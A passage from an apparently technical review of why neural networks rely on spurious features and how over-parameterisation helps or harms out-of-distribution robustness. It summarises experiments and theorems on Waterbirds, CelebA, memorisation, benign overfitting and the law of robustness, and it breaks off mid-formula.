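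In a second set-up, Marty and colleagues gave 15% of the images the wrong label for their digit, so that shape could predict the label at most 85% of the time. They also marked each image with one of 100 watermark patterns, which indicated which of two colour codes applied. A network that memorised all the patterns could combine watermark and colour to predict the label exactly, but this rule was complicated and would fail on any image from outside the domain. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate sizes of the training set, then relied on it less as more data led them to learn the watermarks. Adding examples from the same narrow domain can therefore discourage one shortcut and later encourage another.

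Across all configurations, the training-set size at which the theory predicted a switch correlated at 0.976 with the size at which the networks switched. The networks were small, with two hidden layers, and were trained on toy images. Marty and colleagues estimated $L(p)$ by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative and recording how much data they needed to learn it. A "simple" rule is therefore one that such a network learns from little data. This measure makes switches predictable but does not explain why networks learn colour more easily than shape.

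## How spare parameters can help a network keep a spurious feature

A network that relies on a shortcut gives wrong answers on training examples that don't fit the shortcut. Those errors raise the training loss, and training can remove them by moving the network towards a better rule. If the network has enough spare parameters, training can instead memorise the exceptions and leave the shortcut in place. This is the main argument that over-parameterisation harms performance outside the training data.

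Standard networks can memorise on the scale this would take. Researchers have trained them on copies of CIFAR-10 with random labels, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "aeroplane". The networks fitted every label with unchanged settings and only a modest increase in training time, but did no better than chance on new images. On ImageNet, a network fitted 95% of 1.2 million random labels. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too and still learned from the rest. A network can therefore combine a general rule with many memorised exceptions, but these experiments don't show whether the rule will be a good one.

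### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tested this on two sets of photographs. Each has a core feature, which predicts the label under all the conditions considered, and a spurious feature, which predicts it in training but not everywhere. In Waterbirds, the images are cut-out birds pasted onto pictures of a lake, an ocean or a forest, and the label is "waterbird" or "landbird". The spurious feature is the background, because most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is blond or not blond, and the spurious feature is gender, because few of the blond people are men.

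The label and the spurious feature together divide each dataset into four groups. The smallest groups are waterbirds on land in one dataset and blond men in the other, each about 1% of its training set. A network that classified birds by background alone would have a low average error but misclassify nearly every waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measured the worst-group error, the error rate in the group where the model does worst.

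They also changed the loss so that small groups count for more. If $\hat p_g$ is the fraction of training examples in group $g$, the reweighted loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big).$$

An image from a group that makes up 1% of the data has a weight of 100, and all four groups contribute equally to the total. This weighting requires someone to record the group of every training image.

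For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ten-layer ResNet and varied its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained network, converted the output into 1 to 10,000 random features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features. The table gives worst-group test errors in per cent.

| Data and loss | Small models, which still make training errors | Large models, which make none |
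|---|---|---|
| CelebA, reweighted | 25.6 (width 1) | over 60 |
| CelebA, ordinary | over 50 | over 50 |
| Waterbirds, reweighted | 26.6 (90 features) | 42.4 at best |
| Waterbirds, ordinary | about 44 | about 44 |

With the reweighted loss, the large models fitted every training image of a blond man but misclassified most of the new ones. The small models could not fit them all. The narrowest CelebA network misclassified 12.4% of its worst group in training, but what it had learned also worked on new images. Average test error fell as model size increased on both datasets, so a developer who looked only at the average would have picked one of the large models.

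With the ordinary loss, the worst-group error was high at every network size. The extra parameters did harm by cancelling the benefit of reweighting, which networks trained with the ordinary loss never had.

### Why memorising the exceptions can be the easier solution

A large model could also fit the training set by using the core feature and memorising the examples for which that feature indicates the wrong label. To find out why this doesn't happen, Sagawa and colleagues built artificial data in which they controlled both features. Each of the 3,000 examples has 100 numbers that indicate the label and 100 that indicate the spurious attribute. The numbers for the label are much noisier, with a variance of 100, compared with 1 for the attribute. The attribute agrees with the label in 90% of the examples, which form the majority groups.

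These settings let us estimate roughly how many examples each rule would get wrong and so leave to be memorised. Averaging the 100 core numbers gives a signal of $\pm1$ with noise of standard deviation 1, so the core rule is wrong about 16% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers has almost no noise, so the spurious rule is wrong only on the minority examples.

| Setting | Exceptions to the core rule | Exceptions to the spurious rule |
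|---|---|---|
| 90% majority, clean spurious feature | about 480 | 300 |
| Balanced groups, clean spurious feature | about 480 | 1,500 |
| 90% majority, spurious feature as noisy as the core one | about 480 | about 680 |

In the first setting, the spurious rule has fewer exceptions, and the large models behaved as if they had learned it. Their worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, while the best small model had an error of 28.5%. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious feature with noise, a large model had the lowest worst-group error.

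In these simulations, increasing model size did harm only when the majority group was large and the spurious feature was at least as informative as the core one. With balanced groups, the large models had a lower worst-group error than all the small ones. The count in the table is crude because a model can combine two equally noisy features and do better than with either alone. The last row may therefore be wrong to suggest no harm when the two features are equally informative.

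Why should training favour the solution with fewer exceptions? Sagawa and colleagues answer this for a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and a large number $N$ of pure noise features. When $N$ is large, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles to each other. Adding a multiple of one example's noise vector to the weights corrects the prediction for that example and barely affects any other, which gives an exact meaning to "memorising". Every memorised example makes the weight vector longer by a similar amount. If $n_{\min}$ is the number of minority examples, $n$ the total and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, some classifier that ignores the core feature fits all the data with

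$$\|w\|^2\le a+\frac{b\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2},$$

while every classifier that ignores the spurious feature and fits the data has

$$\|w\|^2\ge\frac{c\,n}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Gradient descent on this problem tends towards the shortest weight vector that fits every example with a fixed margin. If the minority is small enough, this vector uses the spurious feature.

The resulting theorem gives a worst-group error of at least 2/3 when $N$ is large enough. Without noise features, the reweighted classifier can have an error below 1/4. The proof requires that minority examples make up at most one in 2,001 of the data, which is much rarer than blond men are in CelebA. The theorem therefore shows that the mechanism can operate, but it doesn't predict the errors measured on photographs.

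The same analysis explains why reweighting stops working. Once a classifier can fit every example, gradient descent tends towards the same shortest vector however the loss weights the groups. Removing majority examples changes the result because it leaves fewer examples that the core rule gets wrong. Sagawa and colleagues cut every group down to the size of the smallest, which left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data. A large network trained on this remainder had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted network, and the two had similar average errors (11.1% and 11.3%). On the reduced data, larger models did better on both measures. Penalising large weights strongly enough to prevent a perfect fit also lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models.

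Subsampling is the best evidence here about causes, because it removes the harm while keeping the large network. This shows that size did damage only in combination with the make-up of the training set. However, subsampling raises the average error, which was 4.6% for large networks trained in the ordinary way on all of CelebA.

*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) isolates the role of memorising in another way. In its example, a classifier must tell cows from camels, and 90% of the training animals stand on the expected background, grass for cows and sand for camels. The background signal is stronger than the animal's, so the classifier learns it first. If the images have no random detail of their own, the only errors left are on animals with the unexpected background, and training corrects them by shifting weight to the animal itself. If each image does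 have such detail, the classifier uses it to memorise those animals, the loss falls to zero, and the weight never shifts. Bayat and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. In the limit they consider, a classifier trained on images with random detail labels every new image by its background, while one trained on images without it labels every new image correctly.

Both classifiers in that theorem have the same number of weights and differ only in their opportunity to memorise, which suggests that parameter count is the wrong measure of the risk.

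Bayat and colleagues also designed a remedy that trains two helper networks on different halves of the data, has each predict the half it has not seen, and raises the loss on examples the helpers get wrong. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.2% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 92.4%. These results fit the mechanism but are weak evidence for it, because other methods that give more weight to difficult examples achieve gains of a similar kind.

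### When the core feature is perfect

In Sagawa and colleagues' artificial data, the core feature is noisy, so the spurious one provides extra information. They acknowledge that this need not be true of other data. For example, a road sign's shape is normally enough to identify it, so one might expect a network not to use the background.

A simple case seems to confirm this. Let the core and spurious features each be $+1$ or $-1$, with the core feature always equal to the label and the spurious feature equal to it 99% of the time. The examples then lie at the four corners of a square, and the classifier with the widest margin is the line that separates them by the core feature alone, however rare the examples at two of the corners are. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) set out to explain why trained classifiers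 nevertheless use spurious features in tasks where the core feature is fully predictive.

They base their explanation on an experiment with images of handwritten digits. They converted the images into enough random features for a linear classifier to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 without error, then measured the shortest weight vector that does so with a margin of one. This vector got longer as they added training examples. They don't prove that this must happen, but suspect it does because larger samples contain more rare and difficult cases.

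Now attach to each digit one more number, $+1$ or $-1$, which agrees with the label for most of the digits. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the shortest vector that fits all the digits by their shape, and $w_{\min}$ the shortest that fits only the minority, where the extra number disagrees with the label. The minority has far fewer examples, so $w_{\min}$ is shorter. It takes less length to let the extra number deal with the majority and to fit only the minority by shape. Nagarajan and colleagues call the difference in length a geometric skew. With $r=\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, they prove that the weight on the spurious number satisfies

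$$1-2\sqrt{r}\;\le\; w_{\text{sp}}\;\le\;\frac{1}{r}-1.$$

If $r=0.04$, the weight is at least 0.6. Flipping the sign of the spurious number then lowers a majority example's margin by at least 1.2, so an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified. If the minority is nearly as hard to fit as the whole set and $r=0.8$, the weight is at most 0.25, and the same example still has a margin of at least 0.5 after the flip.

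The argument is about linear classifiers, but Nagarajan and colleagues also use it to interpret failures of deep networks. In one test, they drew a line in a single colour channel of every CIFAR-10 training image, whatever its class, and made the line brighter in the test images, as a faulty camera might. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least 27%. In another test, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, with no link between tint and animal. Accuracy on greenish test images fell by at least 20%. They traced this drop to a correlation between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels, which no one looking at the pictures would notice.

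They also found a second mechanism, the statistical skew, which doesn't involve memorising. Early in training, all examples have a similar loss, so the first steps follow the average of the data and give the spurious feature some weight. The steps get smaller as the loss falls, so removing that weight takes extremely long. Even where the ideal solution ignores the spurious feature, the feature's share of the output shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Increasing the training time from a thousand units to a million only halves that share.

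To separate the two mechanisms, Nagarajan and colleagues made a training set with two copies of every image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it did not. They then repeated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image leaves the geometry unchanged, yet networks trained on the imbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature. This imbalance could affect a small network too. They describe their results as agnostic about over-parameterisation, and they did not compare models of different sizes. In the geometric account, spare parameters matter because they let a network fit every training example.

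### A theorem about every rule that fits the data with a margin

These arguments depend on gradient descent favouring short weight vectors, but *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no training method can fit the data perfectly and still ignore the spurious feature.

They suppose that the data come from two environments, for example X-ray scans from two hospitals. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input has the distribution

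$$x\mid y\;\sim\;\mathcal N\big(y\mu_c+\theta y\mu_s,\;\sigma^2 I\big).$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the core signal, which is the same at every hospital, and $\mu_s$ is the spurious signal, which is perpendicular to $\mu_c$. Each hospital has a value of $\theta$. The spurious signal agrees with the diagnosis at $\theta=1$, is absent at $\theta=0$, and is reversed at $\theta=-1$. The training data contain $N_1$ scans from a hospital with $\theta_1=1$ and $N_2$ from a second hospital with a different value, and each scan is labelled with its hospital. A classifier's robust error is its highest error at any hospital with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1.

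Wald and colleagues consider any margin up to $1/(4\sqrt{N})$, where $N=N_1+N_2$, and a range of values of $\theta_2$ that includes 0. They show that one can choose the signal strengths, the noise and the number of dimensions so that three things hold with high probability. First, a simple rule fits all the data with that margin. Second, a two-stage method finds a classifier whose robust error is as small as one likes. Third, every method that fits all the data with that margin has a robust error of at least one half, which is no better than guessing.

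The proof starts from the error of a linear classifier $w$ at a hospital with a given $\theta$,

$$Q\!\left(\frac{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle+\theta\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),$$

where $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. If the classifier responds at least as strongly to the spurious signal as to the core signal, then at $\theta=-1$ the numerator is zero or negative, and the error is at least one half. It remains to show that the margin forces this to happen.

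The directions $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ are random, and the learner knows them only through the data. In a space with many more dimensions than examples, any part of $w$ outside the span of the training examples is almost at right angles to both signals and has next to no effect. The classifier is therefore, in effect, a weighted sum of training examples,

$$w=\sum_i\beta_i y_i x_i.$$

The examples are themselves almost at right angles to each other, so the classifier can give an example a sizeable margin only by including a sizeable amount of that example. This applies to every scan from the first hospital, and each of them brings in a little of $\mu_s$. The noise in the scans largely cancels in the sum, while the spurious signal adds up. The ratio of the two responses comes out at roughly

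$$\frac{\langle w,\mu_s\rangle}{\langle w,\mu_c\rangle}\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\|\mu_s\|^2}{\|\mu_c\|^2}\cdot\frac{N_1\gamma}{\sqrt{N_2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the margin. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the core signal, this exceeds one.

The two-stage method avoids the problem by not requiring the margin. It first builds one classifier per hospital by averaging that hospital's examples, each multiplied by its label. Then, on fresh data, it looks for a mixture of the two classifiers that gives positive cases the same average score in both hospitals. If $\theta_2=0$, the mixture must give the first hospital's classifier almost no weight. The second stage fits only two numbers, so it is not over-parameterised, even though the first stage is.

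Wald and colleagues tested five established methods for suppressing spurious features in simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other. In low dimensions, these methods had better robust accuracy than ordinary training, but they lost this advantage as the dimension grew and they began to fit the data perfectly, while the two-stage method kept its advantage. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise the rate of missed positives between backgrounds stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 random features and no training errors. In the two-stage method, the same penalty reduced the difference in missed-positive rates by 20% on average, whatever the number of features.

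The theorem is more general than the one by Sagawa and colleagues, since it covers every training method and can hold even when the two environments contribute equal amounts of data. But it shows only that bad settings exist, and those settings are somewhat special. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as the square of the number of examples. The theorem also doesn't apply to a classifier that labels every training example correctly but only by a tiny margin. And it assumes the learner starts with no information about where the core signal lies, whereas a network pretrained on other images may well have some.

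### Larger networks under ordinary training

Most developers have no group labels and train with the ordinary loss. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) studied this case in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model, and started training from either random or pretrained weights. Besides Waterbirds and two CelebA tasks, they used MultiNLI, where the model has to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The spurious feature there is a negation word such as "not".

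In almost all of these settings, larger models did not have a higher worst-group error than smaller ones. For networks trained from scratch, size made little difference. For pretrained networks, the error fell steadily as size increased on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and stayed about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers.

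This agrees with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, who also found no harm from size with the ordinary loss. Their small models did well with the reweighted loss because it heavily penalised mistakes on rare groups, and the models were too small to avoid those mistakes by memorising. Pham and colleagues used the ordinary loss, which removed the first condition, and trained their models until the average training accuracy was close to 100%, which mostly removed the second. Their experiments show that a developer without group labels has no reason to choose a smaller network, but leave open whether memorising is harmful, since networks of every size may have been doing it.

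The benefit of size for pretrained models also depends on the make-up of the data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison with pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters and balanced the classes, such as blond and not blond, which requires no group labels. With a suitable form of balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy, by up to 12% among those that fitted the training set perfectly. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well past the size at which training errors disappeared. Without balancing, or with the wrong form of it, increasing model size had no effect or lowered worst-group accuracy. The clearest declines were on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be classified as toxic or not.

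The right way to balance classes depends on the dataset. Drawing examples from the smaller class more often, or giving them more weight, worked at first on CelebA and CivilComments, but worst-group accuracy collapsed as training went on. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the few minority examples they were repeatedly trained on, much like the failure of reweighting in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments. Discarding data from the larger class avoided this collapse on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds, because landbirds are the larger class there and discarding them also removed many of the already rare landbirds on water.

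More recently, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analysed the ordinary loss. It measures reliance on a spurious feature by replacing the main object in an image, such as a boat on blue water, with an unrelated object and computing how far the model's output still varies with the original label. For plain linear regression with more examples than weights and no penalty on large weights, this quantity is zero on average, because the core feature is fully predictive and the spurious feature adds nothing to it. A moderate penalty makes the model spread its weight over both features, so the quantity is no longer zero on average.

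Bombari and Mondelli then prove that a model with many more random features than training examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with a penalty, even if nobody has added one. The strength of this hidden penalty is

$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{p\,\mu_1^2}\,\lambda.$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples, $2d$ the number of inputs, $p$ the number of parameters and $\lambda$ the explicit penalty. The ratio $\tilde\mu^2/\mu_1^2$ measures how non-linear the model's units are. When $\lambda=0$, $p$ drops out of the formula, so making an already over-parameterised model larger should have no effect. This agrees with the flat results of Pham and colleagues for networks trained from scratch, although those networks differ greatly from the random-features model. The type of unit matters more than the model's size. In two simulations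 with the same data, a model with tanh units, a common type, relied on the spurious feature, while one with almost linear units hardly did.

The result complicates Drenkow and colleagues' list of causes, which includes both too many parameters and too little regularisation. In this model, spare parameters do harm because they act as additional regularisation. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, given enough data, the penalty that minimises error on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A very strong penalty reduces that reliance towards zero, but only by shrinking all of the model's outputs.

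## Why larger networks are often more robust

A network can use spare parameters for more than memorising exceptions. Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that practitioners keep reporting that larger networks do better on unfamiliar data, while much of the theory either cannot explain this or predicts the opposite. Spare parameters could help in several ways. Some of the arguments are about ordinary test data, some about attacks and some about shifts in the inputs, so they don't all apply equally well to blurred or foggy images.

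### Fitting noise without doing harm

Some training labels are wrong or arbitrary, and a network that interpolates fits those too. Classical statistics predicts that this will ruin its predictions, and linear regression with fewer weights than examples does behave that way. For Gaussian inputs, $m$ examples, $n_0$ weights and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, give the average error on new data from the same distribution, not counting noise in the new labels, as

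$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n_0}{m-n_0-1}.$$

With 100 examples, this comes to about $\sigma^2$ for 50 weights, $10\sigma^2$ for 90 and $98\sigma^2$ for 98. A model with almost as many weights as examples can only just fit the noise, and it needs extreme weights to do so.

Beyond that point, many settings of the weights fit every example, and training tends to end at one with small weights. Test error then often falls again as the model grows. Researchers call this rise and second fall double descent.

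A model can even fit noisy labels exactly and still predict well, which goes by the name of benign overfitting. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, describe how this works. Suppose the inputs vary a lot in $k$ major directions and only a little in a very large number of minor ones, and the labels depend mainly on the major ones. A linear model can absorb the noise in the labels by using the minor directions, where each training example has a pattern of its own. A new example is almost at right angles to all of those patterns, so the absorbed noise hardly affects the prediction for it. The error due to noise is at most of order

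$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{k}{n}+\frac{n}{R_k}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $R_k$ is the effective number of minor directions. With 1,000 examples, ten major directions and 100,000 minor ones, each term in the brackets is 0.01. With only 2,000 minor directions, the second term would be 0.5.

The same geometry lets a classifier memorise the few waterbirds that appear on land. Memorising noisy labels is harmless, but memorising these examples is not, because they are the only evidence against classifying birds by their background.

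### A network picked at random

A large network's tendency to reach good solutions might come from gradient descent or from the architecture itself. To isolate the architecture's effect, Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a training method that picks the weights uniformly at random, within a fixed range, from all the settings that fit the training data. Nobody could run this method on a real network, but it does not itself favour simple solutions.

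Suppose the large network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and a smaller one of width $w$ and depth $d$ would already compute the right labels. Madhow and Wang prove that, with high probability, the randomly chosen network is wrong on a fraction of new inputs of order at most

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. A network with 1,000 units in each of ten layers has about nine million weights. If a network with 20 units in each of three layers explains the data, the numerator is only 600,000. The size of the large network still matters, but doubling its width doubles the bound, whereas it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

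The proof compares the volume of weight settings that reproduce the small network with the volume of bad settings that also fit the training examples. To reproduce the small network inside the large one, copy its weights into $w$ of the $W$ units in each layer and give the other units such negative biases that they never switch on. The weights on connections out of those inactive units, which are most of the weights, can then take any value. Only about $wW$ weights per layer have to stay within narrow ranges, so the copies take up a comparatively large volume. A setting that is wrong on a fraction $t$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with a probability of only about $e^{-tn}$. Once $tn$ is larger than about $wWD$ times a factor that grows with $d$, the copies take up more volume than the bad settings that fit the examples.

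The bound is still too large to be a practical guarantee. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the bound in the example is 12, but an error rate can't exceed 1. The result also allows for a fraction $\epsilon$ of wrong labels, but the bound on the error is then of order $W\epsilon$. For a width of $W = 1{,}000$, it is informative only if fewer than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

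The theorem applies only to new inputs from the training distribution, and a network with a low error rate on those inputs can still fail in rare conditions such as fog. The theorem also requires the small network to give the right labels only for inputs that the training distribution can produce. In the pictures of stars and moons, a tiny network that classifies by position would meet this requirement as well as one that classifies by shape. A bias towards functions that small networks can compute could therefore favour the shortcut of classifying by position.

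### Why a smooth fit needs many parameters

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) give a reason why small networks should be fragile. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. Suppose a network outputs +1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and its Lipschitz constant is $L$. An image with output +1 then keeps a positive output under any change smaller than $1/L$. If $L$ is large, a tiny change could flip the answer.

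Imagine $n$ images with $d$ pixel values each, scaled so that a typical image has a length of about 1, and give them labels of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before looking at the data. In many high-dimensional distributions, such a function is almost constant, because its output rarely strays far from its average. This property is called isoperimetry, and it means that

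$$P\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

for some constant $c$. The average can't be close to both +1 and −1, so the function takes at least one of these values with a probability of no more than about $e^{-d/L^2}$. About half the images need that value. Ignoring constants, the chance that this one function fits all $n$ labels is therefore at most $e^{-nd/L^2}$.

A network offers many functions to choose from. If there are $N$ of them, the chance that any of them fits is at most

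$$N e^{-nd/L^2}.$$

With $p$ parameters of limited size, one can approximate all the functions by a finite list for which $\log N$ is about $p$, apart from logarithmic factors. A fit is therefore very unlikely unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which gives

$$L\;\gtrsim\;\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The full theorem covers labels that are only partly random. It applies to any function whose training error is below the noise level, which means the function has fitted some of the noise. The bound weakens as the function fits less noise.

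CIFAR-10 has $n$ = 50,000 training images and $d$ = 3,072 pixel values per image, so $nd$ is about 154 million. If we ignore constants and treat the labels as +1 or −1, we get the following.

| Parameters | Lower bound on $L$ | Largest change that $L$ could guarantee to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 | 0.02 |
| 1 million | 12 | 0.08 |
| 10 million | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 154 million | 1.0 | 1.0 |

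About 50,000 parameters would be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about 3,000 times as many, or one for every pixel value in the training set. This minimum still applies to a small network trained to imitate a large one, but stopping training before the network fits the noise avoids it.

Bubeck and Sellke also show that the bound is essentially the best possible, by constructing a model that stores every training image and places a smooth bump of the right height around it. This model has $n(d+1)$ parameters, and its Lipschitz constant stays moderate as long as the images lie well apart. In high dimensions they almost certainly do, unless there are enormously many of them. But the model outputs zero for any image that isn't close to a stored one, so a low Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee correct predictions on new images.

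### How far the law applies

Real images don't vary freely in all their pixels, so $d$ should probably be a smaller, effective dimension. If it were 100 for CIFAR-10, five million parameters would bring the bound down to 1. Bubeck and Sellke compare their formula with earlier experiments on handwritten digits. In those experiments, the accuracy under attack of networks trained to resist attacks rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at around three million. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula gives a minimum of one to ten million parameters. For ImageNet, they estimate that 10 to 100 billion are necessary, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the networks that people were training for robustness at the time. They stress that these comparisons are highly speculative.

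The factor $d$ also depends on isoperimetry. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop that assumption and allow any bounded input distribution. The bound then weakens to $\sqrt{n/p}$, which for CIFAR-10 falls to 1 at 50,000 parameters. Under this weaker bound, a network with somewhat more parameters than examples might be able to fit the data smoothly.

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $n^{1/d}$ on how steep a model of any size must be to fit $n$ noisy points in $d$ dimensions. When many points lie in few dimensions, some with different noisy labels end up close together, and any function that fits them has to be steep. For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions the bound is about 1.004, which is no restriction, but in ten dimensions it is about 3. Over-parameterisation is therefore sometimes necessary for a smooth fit, but never sufficient.

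More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the law to accuracy on new data under attack. They show that even a smooth function that fits the noise can have much lower error under small attacks on the training set than on new data. Their bounds do not include the number of parameters, which they note would enter only with further assumptions about the data, such as isoperimetry.

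The Lipschitz constant is also not a natural measure for a classifier, because multiplying all of a network's output scores by ten makes the constant ten times larger without changing any of the network's answers. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, instead use class stability, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier labels differently. They prove, again assuming isoperimetry, that a classifier that fits some of the noise has a stability of at most about $\sqrt{p/(nd)}$ when the dimension is high. A stable classifier therefore also needs about $nd$ parameters. The basic theorem covers a finite set of classifiers, where $p$ is the logarithm of their number. A second version covers networks with continuous weights, using a stricter measure of stability.

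They also trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 128 to 2,048 units per layer, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with widths from 128 to 1,024. All the networks they compared had a training accuracy of at least 99%. To estimate stability, they attacked each image with increasingly large changes until the network's label for it flipped. Stability rose with width and then levelled off, and test accuracy followed a similar curve. The sizes of the weights tracked test accuracy much less closely than stability did.

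These experiments support the idea that width helps, but the wider networks were also more accurate on ordinary images, so the experiments don't show that width improves robustness beyond that gain in accuracy. The fully connected networks were also only about 50% accurate on CIFAR-10. Von Berg and colleagues say that their theory gives no explicit bound on OOD error. The distance to the nearest differently labelled image concerns the worst possible direction, which an attacker would look for, whereas fog would change an image in that direction only by chance. Taori and colleagues also found only weak correlations between robustness to attacks and robustness to natural shifts, which is another reason not to apply the law directly to fog.

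### Extra parameters when the inputs shift

Tripuraneni and colleagues study covariate shift in a model where the inputs are Gaussian and the label is a fixed linear function of the input plus noise. The network has one hidden layer of $n_1$ units, whose incoming weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. The test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs, meaning that they vary more in some directions and less in others, but the labelling function stays the same. They calculate the test error exactly in the limit where the numbers of input dimensions, hidden units and training examples all grow in proportion.

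If there is no penalty on large weights and there are more hidden units than examples, their formula can be written as

$$E = A + B\,\frac{m}{n_1-m},$$

where $m$ is the number of examples. $A$ and $B$ depend on the data, the shift and the type of unit, but not on $n_1$, and $B$ is never negative. The error therefore can't rise as units are added. The second term comes from the random choice of hidden units. When there are barely more units than examples, the predictions depend heavily on which units the network happens to have, and this dependence averages out as the number grows.

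They call a shift harder if it puts more of the variation into directions in which the training inputs varied little. If the overall scale of the inputs stays the same, a harder shift has a larger $B$, so extra units reduce error on shifted data more than error on ordinary data. The invented numbers below use $A=1$ and $B=1$ for ordinary data, and $A=3$ and $B=2$ for shifted data.

| Hidden units per training example | Ordinary error | Shifted error | Gap |
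|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 3.00 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 3.20 | 2.10 |
| 101 | 1.01 | 3.02 | 2.01 |

The gap shrinks from 3 towards 2 but no further, because spare parameters don't affect $A$. In every row, the shifted error is 1 plus twice the ordinary error, so plotting one against the other puts models of different sizes on a straight line. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in real classifiers, where changing a model's size only moved it along the line. A larger network can therefore lose less accuracy under a shift without having more effective robustness than a smaller one.

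The result only compares over-parameterised models with even larger ones, and the error can still peak where the number of hidden units equals the number of examples. Simulations show that the error under a hard shift can also rise over part of the range when the penalty is chosen to suit ordinary data. Because the hidden units are fixed, the model can't show how size affects the features that a deep network learns during training.

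Very large models of this kind behave like linear regression with an additional penalty on large weights. The penalty helps to control the noise here, but in Bombari and Mondelli's analysis a similar hidden penalty made the model rely on a spurious feature. Whether it is useful or harmful evidently depends on the data.

### Shifts that spoil benign overfitting

Tang and colleagues study whether benign overfitting in linear models survives a covariate shift. They show that each of the two terms in the earlier bound gains a factor, which measures how much the variation grows in the major directions for one term and in the minor directions for the other. If both factors stay moderate, and a similar condition holds for the rest of the error, the model does about as well on shifted data as on ordinary data. In the minor directions, only the overall amount of variation matters, not how the shift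 distributes it.

When the test inputs vary a lot in the minor directions, the noise absorbed there affects the predictions. In one example, the training inputs have a variance of 1 in a few major directions and of order $1/\sqrt n$ in roughly $\sqrt n$ minor ones, while the test inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction. One choice of penalty makes the error on inputs like the training ones shrink in proportion to $1/n$, but the error on the shifted inputs doesn't shrink at all. However the penalty on large weights is chosen, the error on the shifted inputs falls no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Discarding the minor directions and then running a regression on the major ones achieves $1/n$ even on the shifted inputs, because the labels in this example depend only on the major directions. With 10,000 examples, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $1/n$ is 0.0001, ignoring constants.

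Hao and colleagues come to a more favourable conclusion about size, using a random-features model with many more units than examples. They add a random shift to each test input, independent of the input itself. As the number of examples grows, the excess error on ordinary data goes to zero, but the excess error on shifted data does not. It is at least of order

$$\sigma^2\tau\left(\frac{q}{h}+s\right),$$

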